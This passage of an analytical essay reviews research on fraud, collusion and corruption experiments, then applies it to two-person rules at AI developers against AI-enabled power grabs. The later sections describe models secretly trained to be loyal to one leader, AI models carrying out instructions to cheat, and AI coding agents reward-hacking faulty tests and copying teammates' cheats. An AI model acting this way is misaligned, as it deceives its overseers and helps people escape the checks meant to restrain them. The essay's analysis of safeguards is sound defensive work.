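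Counting only the perpetrators also understates how many people could expose a fraud. In the 2004 banking study that Cummings and colleagues summarise, someone other than the perpetrators knew in 85 per cent of cases.

The number of perpetrators should matter less than the leak claim implies if bystanders often know about the fraud. Suppose a lone thief has two colleagues who know what is happening, and each of the three people is equally likely to give the fraud away. Adding an accomplice raises the number of potential leakers from three to four, so the predicted median falls from 16 months to 12. If only the perpetrators could leak, it would fall to 8. The 2004 study is too small to show how many people typically know.

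In the 2012 study of fraud in the financial sector, Cummings and colleagues found that employees of the victim organisation detected 54 per cent of the attacks and customers 30 per cent. But in the 47 insider cases with enough information, the fraud was detected an average of almost 32 months after it began.

Frauds by managers lasted 33 months on average, compared with 18 months for frauds by non-managers. A few very long frauds can pull these averages upwards. If frauds come to light at a constant rate, the corresponding medians are about 23 and 12 months, close to those for executives and ordinary employees in ACFE's 2014 survey. Cummings and colleagues suggest that managers benefited from better access to information and less supervision.

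Frauds by some junior employees lasted even longer. The six accountants in the study averaged 41 months, while the 14 customer-service employees averaged 10. Accountants were often the only check on false entries, so the person who should have noticed the fraud was the one committing it. Holding such a job may help a thief more than any number of accomplices could.

Rank could also distort a comparison of individuals and groups in the 2012 study, but in the opposite direction from ACFE's. Only one of the study's 13 collusive cases involved a manager, so nearly all the long-running frauds by managers were either solo offences or cases in which the files did not show whether there was an accomplice. Someone who compared solo and group cases without accounting for rank might find that investigators caught groups sooner, and might wrongly attribute that to leaks.

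Authority can also affect whether the people around a fraudster speak up. *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud* (2015), by Vikramaditya Khanna, E. Han Kim and Yao Lu, examined the ties between chief executives of US companies and their senior colleagues. Records include only detected frauds, so the study separately estimated the chance that a company commits fraud and the chance that the fraud is detected. Companies were more likely to commit fraud and less likely to be caught when the chief executive had appointed more of their top executives and directors.

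Ties from past jobs, education or social clubs had no significant effect. This is a little surprising, given how often friends and relatives have stolen together, though a large company's boardroom is a very different setting from an armoured car. It suggests that gratitude or dependence may keep senior colleagues quiet more reliably than old friendship. It also means that two approvers who owe their jobs to the same person offer weaker protection than two who don't, even if neither has agreed to commit fraud.

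Reporting channels seem to help. In 2016, tips exposed 47 per cent of frauds at organisations with a hotline and 28 per cent at those without one. In 2026, the median fraud lasted 11 months at organisations with a formal way to report fraud and 17 months at those without one. Organisations with hotlines tend to have other controls too, so the hotline may not account for the whole difference. In the 2026 survey, 32 per cent of whistleblowers first told their direct supervisor, which is little use when the supervisor is part of the scheme.

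### Frauds that never enter the figures

All these durations come from frauds that somebody eventually found. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, estimates how many stay hidden. It uses the 2002 collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal. Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors, and journalists, regulators and investors looked at these companies more closely. Frauds that had begun before the collapse were therefore more likely to come to light there than at other companies.

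If Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, the difference in how much fraud was detected shows how much normally stays hidden. Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that only about one-third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. The extra scrutiny of Andersen's clients probably missed some fraud too, so the true share could be lower. They also estimated that about 10 per cent of large US public companies commit securities fraud in any year.

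The method's main weakness is its assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If they were, the comparison exaggerates how much fraud stays hidden elsewhere. The study also doesn't count the people involved in each fraud. Still, falsifying a company's accounts often takes several employees, as it did at WorldCom, so the estimate suggests that many groups keep their secrets for years, perhaps permanently.

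Hidden frauds also weaken the test of the leak claim. The prediction that a pair should last half as long as an individual assumes that every fraud continues until somebody finds it, but a thief may stop, retire or change jobs first. Suppose that only a third of solo frauds are detected and the rest end quietly, again at constant rates. A second member who doubles the rate of detection raises the share detected from one-third to one-half. But the median duration of the detected frauds falls only from 16 months to 12, because many of the frauds that would have run longest end before anyone finds them.

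So even if leaks greatly raise the chance of getting caught, they may shorten frauds only modestly. The median durations still don't show the expected fall. The share of group frauds that came to light would be a better test, but ACFE's surveys can't measure it.

Plots that fail during recruitment, a stage lone thieves skip, are missing too, and their absence makes groups look harder to catch than they are. Suppose 100 employees each need a partner for a fraud. Thirty approach a colleague who reports them, and the other 70 find a willing partner. Only the 70 can appear in a survey of completed frauds. If their median duration is 18 months, adding the 30 failed plots with a duration of zero could cut the overall median to just under 9 months.

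Nobody has a good count of such plots. An employer who learns of one may dismiss the person quietly, and there is no loss for a fraud examiner to investigate. The durations therefore come only from groups that had already found willing partners, and they are weak evidence of how risky it was to look for partners.

### A model of how conspiracies leak

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), by the physicist David Robert Grimes, is the best-known attempt to calculate how the number of people involved affects secrecy, but it deals with much larger groups. To test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings, Grimes estimated how long such a secret could last if each person involved had a small chance of exposing it.

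For a conspiracy with a constant number of members, the probability that it has failed after t years is

L(t) = 1 − e^(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N])

N is the number of people and p is each person's chance of exposing the secret in a year. (1 − p)^N is the chance that all of them keep quiet for a year, so the part in square brackets is the chance that at least one exposes it. Grimes treats that chance as a yearly rate of failure.

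He estimated p from three real secrets that came out. For PRISM, a US National Security Agency surveillance programme, he assumed 30,000 people and about six years of secrecy. For the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, he assumed 6,700 people and 25 years. For a scandal over unreliable forensic evidence at the FBI, he assumed 500 people and six years. If each secret lasted the median time for a conspiracy of its size, p is about 4 in a million for PRISM, almost the same for Tuskegee, and about 245 in a million for the FBI case.

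Grimes used the lowest estimate, which makes secrets last longest. For a faked Moon landing he assumed 411,000 participants, the number of people working for NASA at its peak. The chance that at least one of them would expose the hoax in a given year is then about 81 per cent, and the formula gives a 95 per cent chance that the hoax would fail within 3.7 years.

The calculation works as an argument against enormous conspiracies, but the estimate of p is unreliable. It rests on three cases, all of them secrets that came out. Like the fraud surveys, it leaves out conspiracies that are still secret, and including them would lower p. The head counts are also doubtful. Most of the NSA's staff probably knew nothing about PRISM, and if only 300 people knew enough to expose it, p would be a hundred times higher.

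The formula has mathematical problems as well. The yearly rate can never exceed one, so the median time to exposure can't fall below about eight months, however many people know the secret and however likely each is to talk. The formula also works only while N stays fixed. If N shrinks as members die, the formula can give a falling probability that the secret has already come out, which is impossible.

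Grimes's model is least useful for the small groups that matter to a two-person rule. With his preferred value of p, two conspirators would have an even chance of keeping their secret for about 85,000 years. With the FBI value, the figure is about 1,400 years. Frauds by pairs in ACFE's recent surveys lasted a median of 12 months. Much of the difference arises because a fraud leaves missing money and false records for other people to find, whereas the model covers only exposure by the participants. Like the simple model of fraud, it also assumes that members decide independently whether to talk, which is a poor description of a father and son or of a finance department taking orders from the same boss.

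## Models and experiments on requiring a second person

Researchers can use an economic model to work out when an insider would gain from asking a colleague to collude. In an experiment, they can count the refusals, most of which are missing from surveys and case files.

The experiments suggest that requiring a second person is a substantial obstacle to wrongdoing when the two people decide separately, but a much weaker one when they can talk and share the proceeds. In one test, pairs of officials completed corrupt deals nearly twice as often as single officials.

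### When it pays to bribe a supervisor

Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) is the usual starting point for the economic theory of collusion inside organisations. In his model, an owner employs a worker and a supervisor. When conditions are good, the worker can do the job with little effort but wants the owner to think it was hard. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of the true conditions, which he can hide but not forge, so the worker may pay him to hide it. The owner can prevent this bribery by paying the supervisor at least as much for the proof as the worker could afford to pay for silence, but this adds to the owner's costs.

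Similarly, suppose a clerk can steal $100,000 if a supervisor approves a false payment. There is a 10 per cent chance that investigators catch them, which would cost each of them the equivalent of $300,000 in fines, lost earnings and prison time, so the expected cost is $30,000 each. The supervisor will want at least $30,000 and the clerk can afford to pay up to $70,000, so any bribe in between leaves both better off. Such a bribe is possible whenever the gain from the offence exceeds their combined expected costs.

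On these numbers, requiring a supervisor's approval achieves surprisingly little. A clerk who can act alone would find any theft above $30,000 worthwhile. The rule raises that threshold to $60,000, so it deters only thefts between those two amounts.

However, the sum leaves out the risk of asking. Suppose the clerk offers $50,000, which would leave each of them $20,000 ahead after expected costs. An honest supervisor would report the offer and cost the clerk the full $300,000. If q is the chance that the supervisor is honest, asking pays only if

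20,000 × (1 − q) > 300,000 × q

which requires q to be below about 6 per cent. The clerk has to be 94 per cent sure of the supervisor before saying anything. This is a far stronger deterrent than the supervisor's price, but it depends on the clerk's uncertainty. A clerk whose supervisor is also his brother may have almost none.

### Rewards for reporting and lenience for confessing

An employer can make the supervisor more expensive to bribe by rewarding him for reporting the clerk. The supervisor gives up that reward if he takes the bribe, so the clerk has to pay him that much more. Any reward above $40,000 would make the $100,000 theft unprofitable. The reward can be smaller if the supervisor has to disguise the bribe and so gets less value from it. If he gets only 80 cents of value from each dollar, the clerk's maximum bribe of $70,000 is worth $56,000 to him, and a reward of just over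 $26,000 is enough.

The employer would seldom have to pay the reward, since a clerk who knows about it has good reason not to ask a supervisor to collude. But the reward has to grow with the amount that could be stolen. To protect $10 million, it would have to exceed $9.9 million, assuming the same expected costs and no difficulty in paying the bribe. A supervisor might then be tempted to invent an offence or talk a clerk into one. Tirole avoided this problem by assuming that nobody can forge proof.

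Lenience can lead colluders to confess after the offence. Suppose the clerk and supervisor have each taken $50,000, and the authorities offer to let the first one who confesses go free if he hands back his share. Under this offer, confessing first costs $50,000 instead of $300,000. Keeping quiet still costs only $30,000 on average for someone who is certain his partner will keep quiet too. But if he sees a 10 per cent chance that his partner will confess first, keeping quiet costs him $57,000 on average, so he does better to confess.

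That doubt can also prevent the theft. If both expect to run the same risk, their combined expected cost is $114,000, more than they would steal. Lenience is therefore most useful against partners who don't trust each other, and does little against close relatives. It can sometimes help a group collude, because a partner who would be punished lightly for confessing has less to lose by joining and can threaten to confess if the other refuses to pay him. The psychologist Margarita Leib nevertheless recommends that employers forgive whistleblowers for their own part in wrongdoing, to encourage them to come forward early.

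### Two officials instead of one

Researchers who study corruption often call the two-person rule the four-eyes principle. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested it on 192 participants in Munich. A briber could send an official up to 12 points, which the experiment tripled. The official could reject the points, keep them and do nothing in return, or spend 4 points to give the briber 16. If the official chose the last option, other participants or a charity lost 24 points. The same people played together for ten rounds.

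In some groups, two officials had to decide together. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and tried again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for one minute. The honest option then won unless both rejected it, so either official could veto a dishonest choice.

Single officials completed the corrupt deal 25 per cent of the time. Pairs completed it 47 per cent of the time when each received the full bribe, and 42 per cent when they split it. If each member of a pair had independently agreed a quarter of the time, pairs would have completed it about 6 per cent of the time. Bribers also sent larger bribes to pairs who had to split them, averaging 4.15 points compared with about 3.2 for single officials.

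The design of the game probably accounts for part of this. In any one round, an official earned most by keeping the bribe and doing nothing. Officials had to realise that the bribes would continue only if they returned the favour, and Schikora concludes from their choices and messages that pairs were better at working this out. A clerk who needs one more approval for a false payment doesn't have to work out anything similar. The doubling is therefore weak evidence of what would happen in a payments office, though it does show that a veto gives little protection if neither person wants to use it.

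In *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, Frank, Li and colleagues (2015) got a similar result with groups of three in China and Germany. Groups were more corrupt than individuals both as bribers and as officials, although German women were less corrupt in groups than alone. Li, Bühren and Frank (2015) published the underlying records, which cover 504 students, in *Converted data*.

Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) reached a more favourable conclusion about requiring a second person. They required two people to agree before offering a bribe, whereas Schikora required two to agree before accepting one. *Easier Together* (Verbel, 2024) reports that the requirement did not affect corruption when participants played once but reduced it when they played repeatedly.

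The results may conflict because group members could talk in the two experiments where groups were more corrupt, but not in Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018), a student paper from the University of Passau, tested this idea on 177 people. A firm could offer a bribe to two officials, and both had to accept for the deal to go through. Participants got new partners in each of five rounds. Some pairs of officials could chat for 30 seconds before deciding, and others could not.

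Chatting hardly changed how often each official accepted a bribe, which was 52 per cent of the time with chat and 50 per cent without. But it raised how often both officials accepted from 25 to 41 per cent. The 25 per cent is what we would expect if two officials decided independently and each accepted half the time. Chatting made officials more likely to agree with each other, including on refusing, as the share of cases in which both refused also rose, from 25 to 38 per cent.

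Even the pairs who talked accepted fewer bribes than the 50 per cent that one official from the silent groups would have accepted deciding alone, so the second person seems to have blocked some deals. Horten didn't confirm this with a single-official treatment, and rewarded participants with snacks. The result also can't fully explain why the earlier experiments conflict, because they differed both in whether the two people could talk and in which side of the bribe needed two people.

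Verbel's own experiment separates a person's willingness to take part from the chance that an offence happens. She asked 174 students in Nottingham whether, as an official, they would accept a bribe if they and a citizen would each gain 20 points and a third person would lose 40. She also asked whether they would embezzle money alone, with the same gains and losses for all three people. Fifty-nine per cent would accept the bribe, and 50 per cent would embezzle.

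Verbel attributes the difference to shared responsibility. In a separate group of 45 students, most rated all the corrupt choices as very socially inappropriate, so it seems unlikely that participants saw nothing wrong with bribery.

Still, the bribe needed a second willing person. Sixty-one per cent of the students would offer it as the citizen, so a randomly matched pair would complete it about 36 per cent of the time (61 per cent of 59 per cent). Requiring a partner made people more willing to take part, but it would have cut the number of offences by more than a quarter. A thief who can choose his partner would succeed more often than these random pairs.

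### Sharing the profit from a lie

*The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015) reports the best-known experiment on joint dishonesty, in which 280 people in Germany played a dice game in pairs. The first player rolled a die in private and reported a number. The second saw that number, rolled another die in private and reported a result. In the main version, each earned the reported number in euros if the two reports matched and nothing otherwise. They played 20 rounds, and nobody could check what they had rolled.

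Honest players would report a double (two matching dice) in one round out of six on average. Pairs who shared the profit reported doubles in 81.5 per cent of rounds. Another 36 people, who each rolled both dice themselves, reported doubles in 55 per cent.

Weisel and Shalvi also varied the second player's pay while keeping the first player's fixed. The last column of the table estimates how often players reported a double when the dice had not produced one. If they lied in a share x of those rounds, the proportion of reported doubles would be 1/6 + 5x/6.

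| How the second player earned money | Doubles reported | Estimated rate of lying |
|---|---|---|
| The value of the double, like the first player | 81.5% | 78% |
| €6 for any double | 76.5% | 72% |
| €1 for any double | 61% | 53% |
| €1 whatever happened | 41.5% | 30% |
| Played both parts alone | 55% | 46% |

In the two €1 rows, making the euro depend on a match raised the estimated rate of lying from 30 to 53 per cent. Gneezy, Saccardo and van Veldhuizen (2016), in *Bribery*, found something similar with referees who judged a contest between two people. Bribes distorted a referee's judgement when her decision affected her pay, because she could keep only the winner's bribe, but not when she kept both bribes regardless of who won.

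Players also followed their partners' behavior. In the version with shared profit, five first players reported a six in every round, and all five of their partners matched them every time. Only five of the other 15 second players matched their partners in every round. A partner who lies openly signals that lying is acceptable and carries little risk.

Weisel and Shalvi got much the same results in Britain, where doubling the payoffs made no clear difference. Du, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative Settings Increase Dishonesty*, also found more lying in pairs when the partners sat face to face. But *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* notes that a repeat of the shared-profit version found a smaller effect. Loyalty to the partner may not explain the lying, since *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports that commitment to another person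 did not affect how honest people were.

*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined 123 experimental treatments with 10,923 participants. In the versions of the dice game with shared profit, second players reported doubles 52 per cent of the time on average, well above the honest rate. This was far below the 81.5 per cent in Weisel and Shalvi's original experiment, and slightly below the 55 per cent for their lone players. The paper covered only groups, so it doesn't show how much more groups lie than individuals, but the original experiment probably exaggerates the difference.

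The scale used to compare different games runs from 0, for honesty, to 100, for the most profitable lie possible. The average score was about 36. Groups scored 17.5 points lower when their lies hurt a charity or other participants instead of the experimenter's budget. Unequal payoffs lowered the score by about 10 points, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 22 points to a rise of 2. Many of these unequal payoffs still gave everyone something for lying, so the comparison doesn't test how an approver who gains nothing would behave.

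For k-of-n approval, the effect of group size matters more. Groups of three scored only about one point higher than groups of two, but the margin of error is almost 20 points in either direction, so the experiments don't show whether a third approver would help.

These games may also be too different to average together. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, criticised an earlier review of lying experiments, arguing that even studies with the same simple coin-flipping task can differ too much to combine. Leib and colleagues adapted their scale from that review and found that almost all the variation between treatments came from real differences rather than chance.

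### A second person who gains nothing

In most of these games, the second person profits by agreeing. An approver in a payments office normally earns the same salary whether or not a payment goes through, and profits only if the thief offers a share. The dice players who received a fixed €1 are closer to that approver. They lied much less than the others, and their dishonesty cost the experimenters 78 per cent less than with shared profit. Yet they still lied in an estimated 30 per cent of the rounds where they could, purely to help a stranger. Unlike an approver, though, they had not been told to check the first player's report.

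Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*, studied a second person whose only role was to report. Between 2020 and 2022, they had 2,506 participants in nine countries play a game in which an investor could bribe a public servant at the expense of a third person. Some investors also faced a monitor, who could give up 5 points to report the offer. If reported, the investor had a 50 per cent chance of losing 20 points.

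The monitor received nothing from the bribe and lost money by reporting it, so a purely selfish monitor would have kept quiet. Investors were still about 10 percentage points less likely to offer a bribe when a monitor was present. The effect came from investors' belief that the monitor would report them. Those who held this belief were about 20 percentage points less likely to offer a bribe, and once Alysandratos and colleagues accounted for it, the monitor's presence made almost no difference.

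This fits the game's payoffs. An investor who got a bribe of 10 points accepted would gain 5, while a report would take 10 from him on average. The offer was worth making only if he thought the chance of a report was below one half. Investors judged that chance poorly, since they feared German monitors most although American monitors reported more often. An approver may therefore deter theft by having a reputation for reporting, even if the reputation is undeserved.

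Nobody in the game could bribe the monitor, so the result shows the value of a second person only when the thief cannot bribe them. The game did not test how long a monitor would stay honest if the thief could offer a share of the gains.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

Most participants in these experiments were students who stood to gain a few euros or pounds and faced no punishment. The lack of punishment probably makes people look more corruptible than they would be at work. Leib and colleagues excluded experiments that punished lying. In their data, groups in laboratories scored 47 on the dishonesty scale, compared with 13 for groups in the field, although most of the field studies were laboratory-style games played outside the laboratory. The effect of larger sums is harder to predict. Doubling the payoffs had little effect in Weisel and Shalvi's experiment, but we can't infer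 from that what someone would do for a million dollars.

The experiments also remove most of the difficulty of recruiting a partner. The researchers supply one, and a participant who receives a corrupt proposal usually can't report it, so proposing carries much less risk than it did for the clerk in the earlier example. The results are therefore better evidence of how people respond to a proposal than of whether they would risk making one. Participants were also mostly strangers rather than friends, relatives or subordinates.

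*Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (2025) describes a newer experiment in Adelaide, in which 248 people worked in pairs and each chose whether to cheat. The computer then picked one member's choice at random and carried it out, so a pair could cheat even if only one of them had chosen to. The experiment is about shared responsibility for cheating, and can't show what happens when both people have to agree.

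Klaus Abbink tested job rotation in the laboratory in 2004, using a game similar to Schikora's. Bribers who faced a different official in every round paid smaller bribes than those with a fixed partner, and officials made fewer harmful decisions in return for bribes. Corrupt deals in the game depended on trust built up over several rounds, and rotation left no time for that trust to form. Mandatory leave works differently, by letting a stand-in with no stake in hiding problems see the absent employee's records.

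It is harder to measure what such controls achieve in real workplaces, because employers that adopt them also tend to differ in other ways. The best solution is to assign the control at random. Benjamin Olken did this with government audits of road projects in more than 600 Indonesian villages, in a 2007 study that Alysandratos and colleagues cite. Raising the chance of an audit from 4 per cent to certainty cut unexplained spending by about 8 percentage points. The auditors were outsiders with no share in the projects, but they checked the money after it was spent, so the study did not test joint approval. Some of the corruption seems to have changed form, as officials in the audited villages gave more of the project jobs to their relatives.

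## What the record implies for separation of duties at AI developers

Seizing a state by force has so far required soldiers to obey orders and officials to keep working. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove that need, so that a very small group, or even one person, could stage a coup in an established democracy.

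A leader might replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. He might also have systems trained to be secretly loyal to him and order each generation to build the same loyalty into the next, until an army was using systems loyal to him. A few executives might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design or political strategy. Forethought, a research group, considers senior people inside AI projects the greatest danger, because they may already have the access they need or be able to demand it.

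All this would require AI far more capable than anything available when the report came out in April 2025. But Anthropic, which develops Claude, says in its safety roadmap, updated in October 2026, that its systems could plausibly automate or greatly speed up the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027.

### Proposals to make a power grab need more people

Several of the safeguards Forethought proposes are forms of separation of duties. Different human teams would control different stages of a model's development, even after AI could do all the work. Several people would review all the code. Using a model without its usual safeguards could require permission from more than one person. For military AI, orders would pass through several officials or need their joint approval. Forethought wants these measures to hold against even the most senior executives.

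The RAND Corporation's work on AI security began with a different risk, the theft of a model's weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the model. A thief who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sets out five levels of security against attackers ranging from petty criminals to states. RAND advised developers to reduce the number of people with access to weights, set up insider threat programmes and hire outsiders to simulate attacks.

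Giving fewer people access to a model makes theft harder, but Forethought worries about a few people having sole use of a powerful model. A developer can guard against both risks by letting very few people copy the weights while letting many use the model and see what others do with it.

In July 2023, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* called for two-party control, a two-person rule, over every system used to develop, train, host and deploy the most capable models. By May 2025, the company had applied this rule to model weights. According to Anthropic's report on its security, an employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation, and the permission soon expires. Some code changes also need extra reviewers.

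That same month, Anthropic amended the security standard behind these measures to exclude "sophisticated insiders", according to its record of policy changes. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. An executive planning a power grab would presumably count as sophisticated, so the amended standard would not cover them.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July goes much further in what it proposes. It recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, developers have controls or monitoring that would stop any employee, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around the rules on using models internally. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it unilaterally.

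OpenAI's public position in October 2023 was vaguer. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said it was investing in "insider threat safeguards" for unreleased weights. Such safeguards may or may not include requiring a colleague's approval.

The case for using such rules against a power grab depends on five premises:

1. The act needs several people.
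2. Whether one of them is willing has little to do with whether the others are.
3. At least one will therefore refuse or report it.
4. The report comes in time and reaches someone who can stop the act.
5. AI cannot stand in for the people who refuse.

The record of theft, fraud and sabotage provides evidence on all of these except the last, because the insiders in it had no AI to help them.

### Does the act need several people?

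Most known insiders acted alone, and many in CERT's files used access their employer had given them. A second approver would stop such people or force them to recruit an accomplice and risk asking someone honest. This is the best reason for two-party control at an AI developer, and it holds even if groups form more easily than defenders of the controls assume. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer convicted in January 2026, copied the company's files himself. If he had needed a colleague's approval, that colleague would at least have had a chance to ask why he wanted the files.

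However, the rule protects only what employees can't take or share without approval. Weights are files that a company can keep in a few guarded places. But no approval rule can cover all know-how about building AI, because it is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out.

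For a power grab, secretly changing a model may matter more than stealing one. Researchers often fine-tune models (train them a little further) in their ordinary work. Forethought warns that any fine-tuning could produce a model that breaks the developer's rules, and that nobody yet knows how to guard against this reliably. If one researcher can fine-tune a model on his own authority, a two-person rule on the original weights won't stop him from producing such a model.

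### Three approvers with the same boss

Suppose a rule requires three approvers, and each would approve an illegitimate request 10 per cent of the time. If they decide independently, the chance that all three approve it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand.

Now suppose they have the same superior, who presses for approval in one attempt out of ten. Under pressure, each approver goes along with probability 0.8. The rest of the time the probability is about 0.022, which keeps each person's overall average at 0.1. If nothing else links their decisions, the chance that all three agree is

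0.1 × 0.8³ + 0.9 × 0.022³ ≈ 0.051

or about one in twenty. That is 51 times the first figure, although each approver is exactly as honest on average as before.

Even one in twenty is too low if the superior is the person planning the power grab. He will press every time, so the chance that all three agree is 0.8³, or 51 per cent. The table shows the same chance for other sets of approvers, assuming that someone outside the superior's control still goes along only 10 per cent of the time.

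| Approvers | Chance that all agree when the superior presses |
|---|---|
| Three subordinates | 51% |
| Five subordinates | 33% |
| Two subordinates and one independent person | 6.4% |
| Three independent people | 0.1% |

Replacing one subordinate with an independent person helps far more than adding two subordinates. On these numbers, a company would need thirteen subordinates to do better than two subordinates and one independent person.

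The 0.8 is an assumption, and nobody has measured it for a power grab. At WorldCom, pressure seems to have worked better on some people than on others. Staff in the General Accounting department made false entries quarter after quarter, while the seven known refusals came from managers in other parts of the company. They all ultimately worked under the same chief executive, so even some distance within a company may help people refuse.

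A leader who can choose among approvers has a further advantage. Suppose any three of ten people may approve, and each is independently willing to collude with probability 0.1. The chance that at least three are willing is about 7 per cent, seventy times the chance that three people named in advance are all willing. A leader who knows his staff may also know which three to ask. He may have appointed them, and Khanna, Kim and Lu linked such appointments to more fraud and less detection.

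### Would anyone refuse?

People may well be more likely to refuse to join a power grab than a fraud. Anyone who helps a colleague seize the state has to live under the result, whereas a clerk who helps a colleague steal gets money at the employer's expense. Forethought notes that mature democracies rarely see even attempted military coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. In the experiments that Leib and colleagues combined, groups also lied less when their lies hurt a charity or other participants.

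However, the people involved in a power grab may not see it as one. The two men who damaged fuel at a nuclear plant believed they were exposing a danger, and some of the fraudsters Free and Murphy interviewed were trying to help their employer. An executive could present a hidden change to a model as protection against a reckless government or a foreign rival. In one of Forethought's imagined scenarios, the head of a national AI project makes its systems loyal to himself because he fears defence officials will turn the technology into a weapon.

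Some employees might also help with a scheme without knowing its purpose, and dividing the work can make this easier. WorldCom's accountants saw only their own department's figures, and an engineer who handles one stage of training may likewise be unable to see that a small change serves a hidden purpose. If development is split between teams, as Forethought proposes, the people who approve a change therefore need to see all of it and have the skill to judge it.

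A refusal also has to end the matter. In four of the seven WorldCom refusals, somebody else made the entry anyway.

### Would a report come in time?

ACFE has never found that investigators caught group frauds sooner than solo ones, and in its 2026 survey the median fraud of either kind lasted 12 months. Detection after a year might be soon enough to stop a slow plot. For example, insiders might try to pass a secret loyalty through several generations of models until armed forces adopted them, which could take long enough for an engineer, an auditor or a bystander to speak up. But an attack that used a powerful model to hack military systems might be over in days.

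A few people at data-labelling firms working for Anthropic used a flaw to get a key to the company's models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They used models for purposes outside their assigned work. The access stayed open for several weeks, including about two with Mythos Preview exposed, until an outsider tipped off the company in April 2026. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, but several weeks would be plenty of time for someone who needed to take only one irreversible step.

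The report must also reach someone with the power to act on it. Steven Brabbs's report to WorldCom's outside auditors did not stop the fraud. Many whistleblowers go first to a direct supervisor, who may depend on the accused.

Under its current policy, Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. They can choose who receives the report, and the options include the officer responsible for the policy and at least one executive who does not work under that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a member of the board must receive it. The policy has no such requirement for complaints about the chief executive. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, but a plot could advance a long way between updates.

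The policy also requires the company to show its full risk reports to at least 200 employees, so more people could notice if something is missing. Forethought also wants important information to go to outside auditors and to legislators from all major parties. An executive cannot dismiss them or set their pay.

### AI in place of an accomplice

A thief who needs help can now ask an AI model instead of recruiting a person. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested whether AI models obey dishonest instructions more readily than people do.

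In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for an agent that would report die rolls on their behalf, and they earned more when it reported higher numbers. In another, participants told an agent how much of their income to declare for a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. Some asked for honesty and others for as much cheating as possible. The researchers gave the instructions to other people, who earned more if they complied, and to four AI models.

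People carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully. The models carried out about 60 per cent in the tax experiment and 95 per cent in the dice experiment. At those rates, in a scheme that needed three agents who decided independently, all three would comply between 2 and 6 per cent of the time if they were people and between 22 and 86 per cent of the time if they were models.

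AI also affected what people were willing to ask for. About 95 per cent of participants were honest when they reported their own die rolls, but only about 15 per cent chose full honesty when they could instead set a machine's goal on a dial between accuracy and profit. An executive with obedient AI systems might ask for a result and leave the method to them, whereas WorldCom's chief financial officer had to ask his staff for particular changes to the accounts. When participants gave written instructions, though, they asked for no more cheating from machines than from people in the dice experiment, and only slightly more in the tax experiment.

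These findings may not carry over to a power grab. The sums were tiny, and a model that misreports a die roll might still refuse to help with a coup. The four models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) are also old.

Köbis and colleagues found that the most effective way to make the models more honest was to add a sentence to the user's instructions that banned the specific lie. General reminders about fairness worked less well. But someone planning a power grab would write the instructions himself and could leave the ban out.

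Forethought would therefore train models to refuse any help with coups or secret loyalties, whatever the user writes. If that training works, a plotter needs a version of the model without it. Approval rules may then matter most for access to such versions and the power to create them, because someone who has such a version may not need human accomplices.

When AI takes over an engineer's job, the company also loses a person who might have refused an order or told the board about it. This is the best argument for Forethought's proposal to keep human teams in charge of each stage of development, even when they are slower than the AI.

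### AI as an approver

An AI reviewer could also make a power grab harder. It has no job to lose and no friends or relatives in the scheme, and it can read every change to the code. Anthropic already uses Claude to help review routine code changes. By January 2027, the company aims to have central records of all its critical development work, with AI searching them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company already monitors most of its internal use of AI agents.

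Several AI approvers may not judge independently. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. Agents using one OpenAI model cheated 7 per cent of the time when they worked alone, but 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

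Suppose three such agents worked in turn, each seeing the accepted work of those before it. All three would cheat about 6 per cent of the time (0.07 × 0.94 × 0.94), compared with 0.03 per cent if they decided independently at the 7 per cent rate. The effect is like that of the shared boss in the earlier example, although nobody gave these agents an order. Vaid's agents were writing code, however, and an agent checking someone else's code may behave differently.

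In one experiment Vaid did use an AI reviewer, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, a strong result for a second approver. But rejecting the cheats did not stop the idea from spreading. Of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the shared record, 59 cheated too, even though the record nearly always marked it as rejected.
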